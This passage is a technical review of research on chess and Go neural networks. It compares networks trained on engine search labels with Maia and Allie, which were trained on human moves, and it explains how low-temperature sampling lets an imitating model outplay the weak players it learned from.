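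Measured by the number of positions examined, the strongest networks had far more search behind them than Braun's did. Monroe and Chalmers, whose network outplayed DeepMind's, used 500 million Leela games of about 200 positions each, with searches of 600 positions per move. That comes to around 60 trillion positions, although Leela would have reused some work from one move to the next, and the training run had time to sample only part of the data.

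### What happens when the search gets shallower

One of Braun's unsuccessful experiments reduced the search used to produce the targets. It trained an extra output to predict how much search each position needed, and gave easy positions less. More than a third of positions then received on average about 36% of the normal search, and almost 9% received an eighth. Agreement with deep searches improved relative to the computation spent, but the resulting players were roughly 60 to 100 points weaker than those from comparable runs with a fixed amount of search.

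A possible explanation, according to Braun, is that a shallow search mostly returns the preferences the network already had, so the network learns little from training on the result. This could also explain why the amount of search hardly mattered in the DeepMind test. DeepMind's oracle was much stronger than its student at every time limit, whereas Braun's teacher differed from its student only in using search. If this explanation is right, how much a network learns from a label depends on how much better the label is than the network's own prediction. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

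In preliminary experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that networks trained on games played by a convolutional version of Leela reached nearly the same strength as networks trained on games played by a transformer version. They infer that the strength of the searching player matters far more than the type of network inside it. They also say that Leela-CF surpassed the model that generated its training data. That model searched 600 positions per move when it generated the data, so Leela-CF could be stronger than the model alone without being stronger than the model with search.

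### What search adds to the same network

Comparing a network's play with and without search is the most direct way to see how much of the planning it hasn't learned. In the DeepMind tournament, searching with 400 simulations per move instead of playing the policy's top choice raised AlphaZero's Elo rating from 1777 to 2470 and Leela's from 2292 to 2858. By the Elo formula, Leela's 566-point gain gives the version with search an expected score of about 0.96 against the version without it. By comparison, enlarging DeepMind's network from 9 million to 270 million parameters gained 274 points.

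The Leela figures also help explain why, in the previous section, Leela's convolutional network seemed to do much better in this tournament than a similar one did later. Ruoss and colleagues describe the network, T82, as convolutional, but Sandmann and colleagues studied a Leela network with the same name and dimensions and describe it as a transformer. If it is the same network, the later tournament compared two different types, and the 250-point discrepancy is much less surprising.

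Braun measured one network over a wider range of search:

| Searches per move | Rating on Braun's scale |
|---|---|
| none (policy only) | 1658 |
| 100 | 2456 |
| 1,000 | 2925 |
| 10,000 | 3114 |
| 100,000 | 3251 |

The first 100 searches add about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase adds only 137. Braun derived the scale from a published calibration of Stockfish 13 at fixed amounts of search, so the ratings are not comparable with DeepMind's. Each match had only 100 games, and the estimates are rougher at the weak end, where a match against a second opponent gave the policy a rating of 1717. The deeper searches also explored more lines in parallel, which reduces accuracy to some extent. None of this could explain a gain of nearly 1,600 points.

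A little search helps so much partly because a network that misses the best move often ranks it near the top. Miłosz and colleagues found that in 71% of the puzzles their starting network got wrong, it ranked the winning move second. A search that begins with the network's highest-ranked moves will soon try it. The network also fails more often as the required line gets longer. The same network, rated 2374 without search, solved 99.9% of mates in one and 58.0% of mates in five.

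Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search would have given the network the right answer. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which Leela's network chooses a wrong move even though the right one is its top choice partway through its layers. They then ran the search that Leela uses to make training targets. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the positions. The search could therefore supply the right answers, but the network did not reproduce them on positions that it had most likely never seen in training. The sample favours the search, because the researchers kept only puzzles where the network would find all the later moves once the first had been played.

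But a better network can replace most of what search adds to a weaker one. In the DeepMind tournament, Leela's network, looking one move ahead, was rated 2418, only 52 points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Braun also trained a network 13 times smaller than the main one on the same kind of search targets. With 100,000 searches per move, it was rated 2873, no better than the main network with 1,000, so the larger network made up for about a hundredfold difference in search.

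If networks are still learning to replace more of the search, progress is slow. The Chessformer design's policy-only rating rose from 2347 to 2374 between 2024 and 2026, a gain within the margin of error. By comparison, searching with 400 simulations raised the older Leela network's rating by 566 points.

### Storing planning and producing it

Every one of these networks learned from labels that were produced by planning. But the networks have not just memorised those labels, since they also play well in positions that Stockfish never labelled. To do that in a fraction of the time and without generating possible replies, a network must have learned something general about how positions lead to results.

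The engine-label results show that prediction can store the results of planning in a compressed form that carries over to new positions. This is weaker than the claim that prediction produces planning, which means that training a network to predict enables it to work out consequences that no planner had to work out for it beforehand. When the labels come from a search, we should expect strong play if either claim is true.

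Different training data could separate the effect of search from the effect of training. The simplest experiment would extend DeepMind's label-time test down to zero. Researchers could label the same positions with Stockfish's evaluation function alone, train a student on those labels, and play it against the evaluation function, with both looking one move ahead. If the student were no stronger than the evaluation function, and students became much stronger once the labels included search, then most of the strength would come from the search. If the student clearly outplayed the evaluation function, training would have added something the labels did not contain, although averaging out the function's errors could explain some of the gain.

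Forced mates allow a cleaner test because their length is known. A network could be trained on positions labelled only for mates of up to three moves, then tested on mates in four and five. Memorized answers would not cover the longer mates, so solving them would suggest that the network had learned a procedure it could extend. The training set would need careful filtering, because an ordinary evaluation of a position can reveal that a longer mate is coming.

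Researchers could also take positions in which a student disagrees with its 50-millisecond oracle and use a much longer search to check which is right. A student that stores the oracle's results should rarely be right when the deciding line is longer than anything the oracle examined. If it were often right in those positions, that would be hard to explain as storage, unless the student recognised a pattern, as Monroe and Chalmers's network may have done with its fortress.

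Much of the existing evidence comes from networks trained only on human games, without engine evaluations. This data still reflects planning, because people calculate variations before they move, but they examine far fewer positions than Stockfish does and make many more mistakes. The planning behind the labels is therefore much weaker, and any strength beyond the players' own must come from something other than that planning.

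## Models trained only on human moves

A network trained on human games learns to predict the move a person played in a given position. The person often had only a few seconds' thought before moving. Engines still have some indirect influence on this data, since Lichess players can have Stockfish analyse their games and learn from the results.

### The Go networks

The first strong results came from Go, where search had made much less progress than in chess. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) trained a 12-layer network to predict the next move in 160,000 games from KGS, an online Go server. The abstract calls these professional games, but the players had a wide range of ranks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author, argued eight years later that next-token prediction could surpass human performance.

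The network's top choice matched the human's move in 55% of positions from games outside its training set. Strong Go programs of the time matched it in 35% to 39%. Huang, a 6-dan player, scored 52%, give or take 6 points, on the same task with a random sample.

Playing the move it rated most probable, the network won 97% of its games against GnuGo, a traditional search program. Against Pachi, which used MCTS, it won 47% when Pachi ran 10,000 simulations per move (about two million positions) and 11% when Pachi ran 100,000. So the network played about as well as a two-million-position search guided by much cruder knowledge, and clearly worse than a search ten times larger.

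The network did have a little help with looking ahead. One of its inputs marked moves that would capture stones in a ladder, a forced sequence that can run across the whole board. A program has to follow the sequence to know whether the capture works. Maddison and colleagues say this input helped only slightly. They also found that the network sometimes misjudged whether large groups of stones would survive, which MCTS handles well.

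Within their experiments, networks that predicted human moves better also played better. The smallest matched 37.5% of human moves and won 3% of its games against GnuGo, while the largest matched 55.2% and won 97%. But Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained a network that matched only 44.4% of moves and still won 86% of its games against GnuGo, so move-matching accuracy alone does not determine playing strength.

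Maddison and colleagues also introduced an idea that later chess models rely on. Most of their games came from weaker players, so a network trained on all of them would mainly imitate weak play. They therefore added an input giving the rank of the player to move. After training, they set this input to different ranks and tested the network against a fixed opponent. It won 49% of its games at 1 dan, 60% at 5 dan and 68% at 9 dan. By the Elo formula, changing the input from 1 dan to 9 dan raised the network's strength by about 135 points, far less than the gap between human players eight ranks apart.

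DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also began with a network trained to predict human moves. DeepMind then added reinforcement learning and search, so AlphaGo's victories are weak evidence of how well prediction alone works. After AlphaGo, engine developers mostly stopped using human games. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes learning from self-play as the de facto standard, mostly preferred to large databases of human games.

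### Maia

Researchers returned to human games when they wanted a program that played like a person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced such a program, Maia, which uses Leela's network design but was trained on games from Lichess instead of self-play games.

Maia is a family of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in its band. It takes the current position and the last six moves by each side as input, and predicts the move the human chose and the probability that the player to move will win. To play, Maia runs the network once and picks the most probable move.

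The researchers tested the networks on about 500,000 positions from each band. They skipped the first five moves by each player, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Versions of Stockfish with different limits on search depth matched 33% to 41% of the human moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. The Maia networks' accuracy ranged from 46%, when the 1900 network predicted 1100-rated players, to 52.9%, when it predicted players in its own band.

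Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players near its own rating band. Among the Stockfish versions, by contrast, those that searched deepest were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including weak ones, so limiting an engine's search makes it play worse without making it play more like a weak human.

Maia's accuracy on mistakes is relevant to Yudkowsky's point that a predictor has to work out which mistake a person is about to make. All the programs predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. But Maia predicted bad moves better than Leela did, even serious blunders, so it had learned something about how people make mistakes as well as what good moves look like.

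The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, which suggests that the 800-point difference in playing strength depends on roughly a third of the moves.

### Search and the prediction of human moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia worse at predicting human moves, which is evidence against the idea that predicting a player means working out what the player works out. When they gave Maia ten simulations of MCTS per move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further simulations made no difference. Search favours winning moves, which people often miss.

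Later work qualifies this finding by showing that search can improve predictions of human moves if it stays close to what people tend to play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) penalised the search for diverging from a policy that imitates humans. In chess and Go, this search predicted human moves better than the imitation policy alone, and it also played better.

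How much search helps depends on whom the program is predicting. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Yiming Zhang (not the Zhang of *Transcendence*), Jacob and colleagues (2024) built a model called Allie and found that search improved its predictions only for players rated 2300 or higher. That makes sense if strong players' moves depend more on calculation and a single pass through the network did not fully reproduce the results of that calculation.

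### Giving the network a rating

Training nine separate networks is wasteful, because each has to learn chess from its own set of games. It also makes the predictions erratic. For the same position, one Maia network may predict the right move, the next a blunder, and the one after that the right move again.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine Maia networks with one that receives both players' ratings. The network sorts ratings into bands and learns an embedding, a list of numbers, for each band. These embeddings influence which features of the position the later layers attend to. Averaged over three groups of players, Maia-2 matched 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of the sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

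Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, which expresses log loss as the number of equally likely moves that would leave the same uncertainty. Maia-2 lowered perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07, equivalent to a drop in log loss from 2.22 to 2.03 bits per move. For comparison, assigning equal probability to 30 legal moves would give a log loss of 4.9 bits.

Allie works more like a language model. It takes the list of moves so far as input, rather than the board position, and treats each of the 1,968 possible moves as a token. Zhang and colleagues initialized Allie with the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 91 million blitz games. It has 355 million parameters and predicts the next move, how long the human will think and who will win.

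Instead of using bands, Allie places ratings on a line. It learns a weak embedding, which stands for a rating of 500, and a strong one, which stands for 3000. For a player rated *k*, it mixes them:

*e*(*k*) = γ · *e*(weak) + (1 − γ) · *e*(strong), where γ = (3000 − *k*) / 2500.

A player rated 2500 has γ = 0.2, so the input is one fifth weak and four fifths strong. Because nearby ratings get similar inputs, the network can learn about 2480-rated players from games between players rated 2450 or 2510.

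Although Allie receives each game only as a list of moves, it learned the rules well enough to apply them in positions that people would hardly ever reach. In games made up of random legal moves, its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when the king was in check. Its estimates of who would win correlated with the results about as closely as Stockfish's evaluations did after a search of a million positions. The comparison favours Allie, which is given the players' ratings, but it shows that a network can learn useful evaluations of positions from human results without an engine.

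Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on the Chessformer design, uses the same mixing formula with the two ends placed at 0 and 5000, so a player rated 2500 gets an equal mixture of the two. The network attaches the embeddings of both players' ratings to each of the 64 squares. On Zhang and colleagues' 884,049 test positions, the models compare as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
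|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest band | 92M | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23M | no | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355M | no | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355M | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5M | no | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, large | 79M | no | 57.1% |

Maia-3 is 1.2 points more accurate than Allie with search overall, but the gain is uneven. For very strong players, Maia-3 is up to 5 points more accurate than the best earlier model without search, and it also beats Allie with search. Making the network larger also helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones. Monroe and colleagues' explanation is that weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50% however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to find, so a better model has more room to improve.

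A larger network improves predictions most where the players think hardest. This is some of the best support in the human data for the idea that predicting skilled players takes skill. It does not show how the network uses its extra capacity, though, and the improvement could come from storing more patterns rather than calculating better.

Some of a model's accuracy at predicting human moves doesn't come from skill at chess. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small Maia-3 the previous seven positions as well as the current one, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gain for low-rated players. The history of a game doesn't affect which move is best, except under a few rules such as the one on repeated positions, but it helps reveal what a player is planning or has overlooked.

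### Results against people

Accuracy figures do not measure how well these models play. The best measurements of that come from Zhang and colleagues, who put Maia and four versions of Allie on Lichess, where the programs played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people over several weeks. They grouped the opponents by rating and calculated each program's performance rating against each group. The table gives the figures for the weakest and strongest groups.

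| Player | How it picks a move | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | network for the band nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie | drawn at random from its policy, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie | most probable move, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie | search, 50 simulations for every move | 1180 | 2318 |
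| Allie | search, 50 simulations on average | 1196 | 2528 |

The figures are based on fewer than 200 games each, on average, so differences of a few dozen points mean little. The 1799 in the third row is almost useless as a measure of strength, because it corresponds to scoring about 98% against beginners, and a much stronger program could hardly have scored more.

The second row of the table is the most direct test of prediction. If Allie predicted 2500-rated players perfectly, drawing moves from its policy would produce a 2500-rated player. Instead, it played at a level of 2136 and scored 11% against opponents at the 2500 level, so errors in its predictions lowered its rating there by more than 350 points. Zhang and colleagues report that, without search, the models blunder pieces in ways that strong players do not. In a survey after the games, opponents repeatedly mentioned blunders late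 in the game.

Always playing the most probable move recovered about 125 of those points. Both versions were set to a rating of roughly 2500 against these opponents, so they differed only in how they chose a move. Allie still played about 240 points below the rating it was set to, and it lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

A small amount of search closed the gap. The last version in the table spends more simulations on moves where Allie predicts a human would think longer. Its policy and state values came entirely from human games, and it played at a level of 2528 with an average of only 50 simulations per move. Spreading the same amount of search evenly across moves gave 2318. The predictions contained enough information to play at this level, but the network could not use all of it in one pass. This fits Hutter's account, in which a predictor still needs a separate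 way to choose.

Maia played somewhat better than the players it learned from, probably in part because choosing the most common move filters out individual mistakes. Against opponents rated about 1100, it played at a rating of 1251, using a network trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1199. Against the strongest group, it had to use its 1900 network and played at a rating of 2138. The size of the lead is uncertain because the figures change with the opponents and Maia's training games include time controls slower than blitz, which Lichess rates separately.

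### Ratings above the training range

Rating inputs would allow a direct test of Sutskever's claim that a good predictor could extrapolate to a person more capable than anyone in its data. Researchers could set the input to a rating no human has reached and see whether the network plays better than the best players it learned from. Maia-3's formula makes this easy, since its strong end represents a rating of 5000 and human ratings stop at around 3000. But setting the input to 3500 does not guarantee play at that level, because the training data included no players with that rating and so did not determine how the network should respond to it.

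The published results do not include this test. Zhang and colleagues used a setting of 2500, which is well within Allie's training range. Monroe and colleagues report playing strengths for Leela-CF, which learned from engine games, but not for Maia-3.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) steered a Leela network with written instructions that could include a rating. At ratings far below any in the training data, the network's play stopped getting weaker and partly drifted back towards stronger moves. Siu and Istead attribute this to the Leela network, whose weights they left unchanged. The result may therefore not apply to a model trained only on human games, but it is a reason not to assume that a trend continues outside the data. Even within the normal range, Allie played below the rating it was set to, and the shortfall was largest at the highest ratings.

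### Chess from text

Some language models learned chess without being designed for it. The best known is GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text, including the written record of a chess game. On the positions in the accuracy table, it matched 53.7% of human moves, more than Maia or Maia-2. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1700 for its rating and notes that it reaches this level by predicting the next move directly, without reasoning in words. Its training data is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many games it learned from or how strong the players were.

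Smaller models allow more control over the data. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) studied a language model trained to predict the moves in chess games. Monroe and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such models reconstruct the board from the list of moves alone.

In spring 2026, Dionisopoulos and colleagues knew of no language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words, but more models have been released since.

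### How strong the predictors are

Without search, the strongest of these models measured so far is Allie, which was rated 2260 in Lichess blitz games against people rated about 2500. This is strong play by ordinary standards, since only about a tenth of Lichess players were rated above 2000 when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, but it is well below the best players in Allie's training data. Maia-3 may be stronger, since its predictions improve most for the best players, but that would have to be tested in games.

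DeepMind's 270M network reached a rating of 2895, about 635 points above Allie's, also in blitz games against people on Lichess. The two ratings were calculated differently, and Stockfish helped the DeepMind network finish games that it was clearly winning, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it. Network size can't explain it either, because Allie's network is larger. The obvious remaining difference is that Allie's training labels gave one human move for each position, while the DeepMind network's gave a Stockfish evaluation of every legal move.

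This supports the sceptic's view that much of the strength of engine-trained networks comes from the search that produced their labels, but not the stronger view that all of it does, since Allie and Maia play well without training on engine labels.

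## How low-temperature play can beat the players imitated

Maia played slightly better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues asked when a model trained to imitate a group of players can score higher than the best player in the group, which they call transcendence. They argue that this requires the program to favour the moves that the network rates most probable, instead of drawing moves at random from its predictions.

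### Why a perfect imitator only matches the average

Suppose *k* players supply the training games, and player *i* plays move *y* in position *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*). Zhang and colleagues assume that one of these players, picked uniformly at random, supplies the move for each position. The moves in the data then follow the mixture

*f̄*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*).

A network trained on this data achieves the lowest log loss by predicting the mixture exactly. The theory assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, so the trained network's predictions match the mixture.

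Each move also has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), which in chess could be the chance of winning after the move. A policy's score *R*(*f*) is its average reward over a set of test positions. The model transcends its sources if its score is higher than maxᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*), the score of the best player.

A model that draws its moves from the mixture cannot do this. Drawing from the mixture amounts to picking one of the players at random for every move and playing what that player would play, so the expected reward is the players' average:

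*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*).

If three players score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, their perfect imitator scores 0.45.

The proof depends on every player being equally likely to supply the move in every position. Suppose half the test positions are endgames and half are middlegames. One player finds the best move in 90% of endgames and 10% of middlegames, and the other does the reverse, so each is right half the time. If each supplies half the moves in both kinds of position, the imitator is also right half the time. But if each supplies 90% of the moves in the kind of position they play well, the imitator is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, with no change in temperature. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unequal weighting might allow transcendence and leave the question for later work.

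The proof is also limited to single moves rather than whole games. For example, a game might have two critical positions, where a mistake in either one loses. If one player always gets only the first right and another always gets only the second right, both lose every game. A model that samples from the mixture gets each position right half the time, so it survives both in a quarter of its games, although its average reward per position is no higher than theirs. So even under the uniform assumption, the proof doesn't strictly limit playing strength. Real players are unlikely to have such neatly opposite weaknesses, though.

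### What lowering the temperature does

Temperature reshapes a policy before the program draws a move from it. In the standard form, a move with probability *p*(*y*) gets the new probability

*p*_T(*y*) = *p*(*y*)^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*(*y′*)^(1/*T*),

where the sum runs over all legal moves. *T* = 1 leaves the policy unchanged. *T* = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely moves. As *T* approaches 0, the most probable move takes all the probability.

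If three players each find the good move in some position with probability 0.4, and each makes a different mistake otherwise, the mixture gives the good move probability 0.4 and each mistake 0.6/3 = 0.2. The good move is then the most likely move, even though every player usually misses it. If all three make the same mistake, the good move still has probability 0.4, but the mistake has 0.6.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move, three different mistakes | Chance of the good move, one shared mistake |
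|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The shared-mistake figures also apply to a model that imitates only one of these players, because each player, when wrong, always makes the same mistake. Lowering the temperature would make that model worse. The improvement in the other column comes from combining players who make different mistakes.

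More generally, if the players choose the good move with probability *p* and spread their mistakes evenly over *m* other moves, the good move is the most common choice whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*m* + 1). With three possible mistakes, *p* only has to exceed 25%.

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although the winning move needs only more votes than any other. In a blog post about the work, they imagine a beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000, who all shout the move they would play. Each of them might blunder several times in a game, but most of them will not blunder at the same moment. So a beginner who always plays the loudest suggestion will avoid most of the blunders.

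The original paper's formula differs slightly from the standard one. It applies the softmax function to the probabilities themselves, rather than to their logarithms, so each move gets a share proportional to exp(*p*(*y*)/*T*). With this formula, a temperature of 1 does not return the original policy. In the example with three different mistakes, the good move's probability would drop from 0.4 to 0.29. The proofs still hold because they rely on what happens at temperatures near zero, where both formulas pick the top move. In the experiments, a temperature of 1 means the original distribution, as in the standard formula.

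### A noisy expert and a panel of specialists

Zhang and colleagues prove for two simple cases that a low temperature lets a network outperform the experts it imitates. In one, a single expert knows the best move in every position but plays a random move with probability ρ. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, the expert plays the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 and each other move with probability 0.03. A network that learns these probabilities can therefore play the best move every time by choosing the most probable one.

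In the other case, the model imitates several specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in one kind of position and randomly in all the others. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves, the nine playing randomly together contribute 0.03 to each move's probability, and the tenth adds 0.1 to the best move's. These are the same probabilities as for the noisy expert, and the most likely move is again always the best one. For the model to beat every specialist, the test positions must include at least two of the kinds, since otherwise one specialist would already be perfect.

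Both proofs assume that errors are spread evenly over all the legal moves, which makes them easy to filter out. But many weak chess players will take the same pawn because it looks free, and Maia could predict some human blunders because they follow patterns. The proofs establish that transcendence is possible, but only an experiment could show whether human players' mistakes differ enough from one another for it to happen in chess.

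### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023. They trained several transformers with 50 million parameters, each only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, and called them ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500.

A ChessFormer reads a game as text and predicts it one character at a time. It has no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings, although the transcripts include the result. To get a rating, each network played 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish, rated 1552, 1842 and 2142. A network lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

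At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the researchers elsewhere rate ChessFormer 1000 at around 1450. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. Both networks surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, and ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its cap at any temperature.

The five-attempt rule probably put low temperatures at a slight disadvantage. At a temperature of 0.001, a network that writes an illegal move will almost always write the same one again, whereas at a temperature of 1 it is more likely to try a different move.

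The networks also differ from the voting theory in two ways. First, a low temperature makes ChessFormer choose the most probable next *character*, which does not always lead to the most probable move. Suppose it gives the pawn move e4 a probability of 0.4 and the knight moves Nf3 and Nc3 0.3 each. The letter N then has a probability of 0.6, so ChessFormer writes N and plays a knight move.

Second, "majority vote" is only a loose description of play after the opening, because most of those positions occur only once in the data. In these positions, the network can only combine the choices that people made in positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this when they mapped the network's internal representations, where positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together.

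### Where the improvement comes from

A lower temperature could help a little in every position or a lot in a few. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish. For each of the model's moves, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same network at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

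| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's top move | Plays one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged 2.15 percentage points per move, which adds up over the roughly 38 moves ChessFormer made per game. Most of it came from a small share of positions, and in some positions the gain was more than 5 points.

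In one of the paper's examples, the queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. As the temperature falls, the probability shifts to a third move, in which the queen takes a pawn and gives check. This resembles the case of different mistakes in the earlier example, since players can go wrong here in at least two ways. The pattern also fits how weak players tend to lose, playing reasonably for most of the game and then making one serious blunder.

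Some of the 2.15 points, however, may come from removing mistakes that no human made. The baseline is ChessFormer itself at a temperature of 1, and a real network makes errors of its own as well as copying those in the data. The effect of these errors can be large. When Allie drew moves from its policy, it played far below the level of the players it was imitating. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ChessFormer found better moves than the players it imitated, and only the ratings bear on whether it played better than they did.

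### Why ChessFormer 1500 stayed at its cap

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who does. If players rated 1500 mostly make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them cannot correct those mistakes.

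To test this, they measured how much players disagreed in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. They used entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, divided by the logarithm of the number of legal moves so that it runs from 0 to 1. As they expected, disagreement was highest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

That is weak support, because there are only three datasets and diversity falls as the cap rises, so anything else that changes with the cap could explain the result equally well. The measure also leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. Entropy also counts all disagreement, whether or not it involves mistakes. Four equally good and equally popular opening moves have an entropy of 2 bits, even though a vote would have no mistakes to correct. That is slightly more than the 1.92 bits in the earlier example, which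 had one good move and three different mistakes.

A small artificial experiment gives more direct support. Five simulated experts sorted random data into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But the distortions were independent by design, and nobody has shown that human chess mistakes are independent enough to produce the same effect.

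A simpler explanation is that all three networks ended up at about 1500 because networks of this kind, with this much training, do not get much better than that. *Tracking vs. Deciding* (Li and Jiang, 2026) makes this more plausible, because it puts Karvonen's chess model at about 1500 as well. That model has 50 million parameters, like ChessFormer, and Zhang and colleagues built their code on Karvonen's. If 1500 is roughly the limit for such a network, the one with the 1500 cap could not have transcended its cap, however diverse its data was.

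The number of parameters alone cannot set that limit. Li and Jiang trained a network with only 28 million parameters that reached a rating of about 2000 in Lichess bullet, the fastest common form of online chess. But it predicted whole moves instead of characters, received the players' ratings as input and learned from games at all levels. Training a larger ChessFormer on the same capped games would help separate the explanations. A rating well above 1500 would mean that the limit was in the network.

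Li and Jiang also found that diversity can help a network track the board, a benefit unrelated to voting. A network that sees only a list of moves must infer where the pieces are, and games between weak players train it to do this in unusual positions. When they trained their 28-million-parameter network only on strong players' games, with some extra material to help it track the board, its rate of illegal moves rose from 1.06% to 1.82% and it lost a match against the version trained on all games. ChessFormer must also track the board this way, so the variety in weak players' games could help it by showing it more kinds of position as well as by making their mistakes cancel out. The entropy measure cannot distinguish these effects.

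### Whether the ratings show what they seem to

The main result compares the rating cap on the human players with the rating ChessFormer earned against engines. ChessFormer's rating comes from its games against weakened Stockfish, Stockfish's ratings come from its games against three Maia bots, and the bots' ratings come from Lichess.

Zhang and colleagues say their main inspiration was the weakest Maia bot, which was trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently achieves a rating of about 1500. In the Lichess trial described in the previous section, however, Maia played at only 1251 against people rated about 1100. If that figure is closer to the truth, the bot's usual rating is about 250 points too high. The error would then carry over to Stockfish's rating and from there to ChessFormer's, inflating the measured effect.

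Subtracting the full 250 points would leave ChessFormer 1000 at 1200 or a little more, still well above its cap, and ChessFormer 1300 at about 1250, slightly below its cap. This calculation is rough, because the 1251 comes from blitz games against weak opponents and the calibration also used the ratings of two stronger Maia bots. Still, it suggests that the result for ChessFormer 1000 is much safer than the one for ChessFormer 1300.

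Time pressure is another possible explanation. People in fast online games play bad moves because they are short of time, and they sometimes lose on time in winning positions. A network trained on their moves never runs out of time, so it could earn a higher rating than they do even if its moves were no better.

This overlaps with the voting explanation, because a blunder made in a hurry is the kind of scattered error that a vote should remove. Losing on time is different, since it lowers a player's rating without leaving a bad move in the transcript. If much of ChessFormer's lead came from avoiding such losses, the lead would show only that computers don't have people's clock problems.

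Researchers could test ChessFormer 1000 against people rated just under 1000, in both slow and fast games. This would remove the chain of calibrations and show how much the clock matters. They could also use an engine to grade the moves that ChessFormer and the humans choose in the same new positions. If ChessFormer's moves were clearly better than those of the best players in its data, neither the clock nor the rating scale could explain the difference.

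### Three ways to outperform a group

Voting is one of several ways to combine what different people know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the chess study, distinguishes denoising, selection and generalisation. The researchers tested all three with an invented body of knowledge so that they could control exactly what each expert knew.

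The researchers kept the structure of a real knowledge base but replaced its people, places and other entities with fictional ones, which gave them about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. They used simulated experts to generate short paragraphs about these entities. They then trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete facts such as who governs a certain place.

**Denoising** is the vote described above. Each expert knew a random share of the facts and made up wrong answers for the rest. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 spread their errors over many alternatives. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert, as the proof about averages would suggest.

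**Selection** works when people mostly speak about what they know, as in the example of the endgame and middlegame players. For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can transcend by selection only if the average of

(reward of *a* − reward of *b*) × (share of data from *a* − share of data from *b*)

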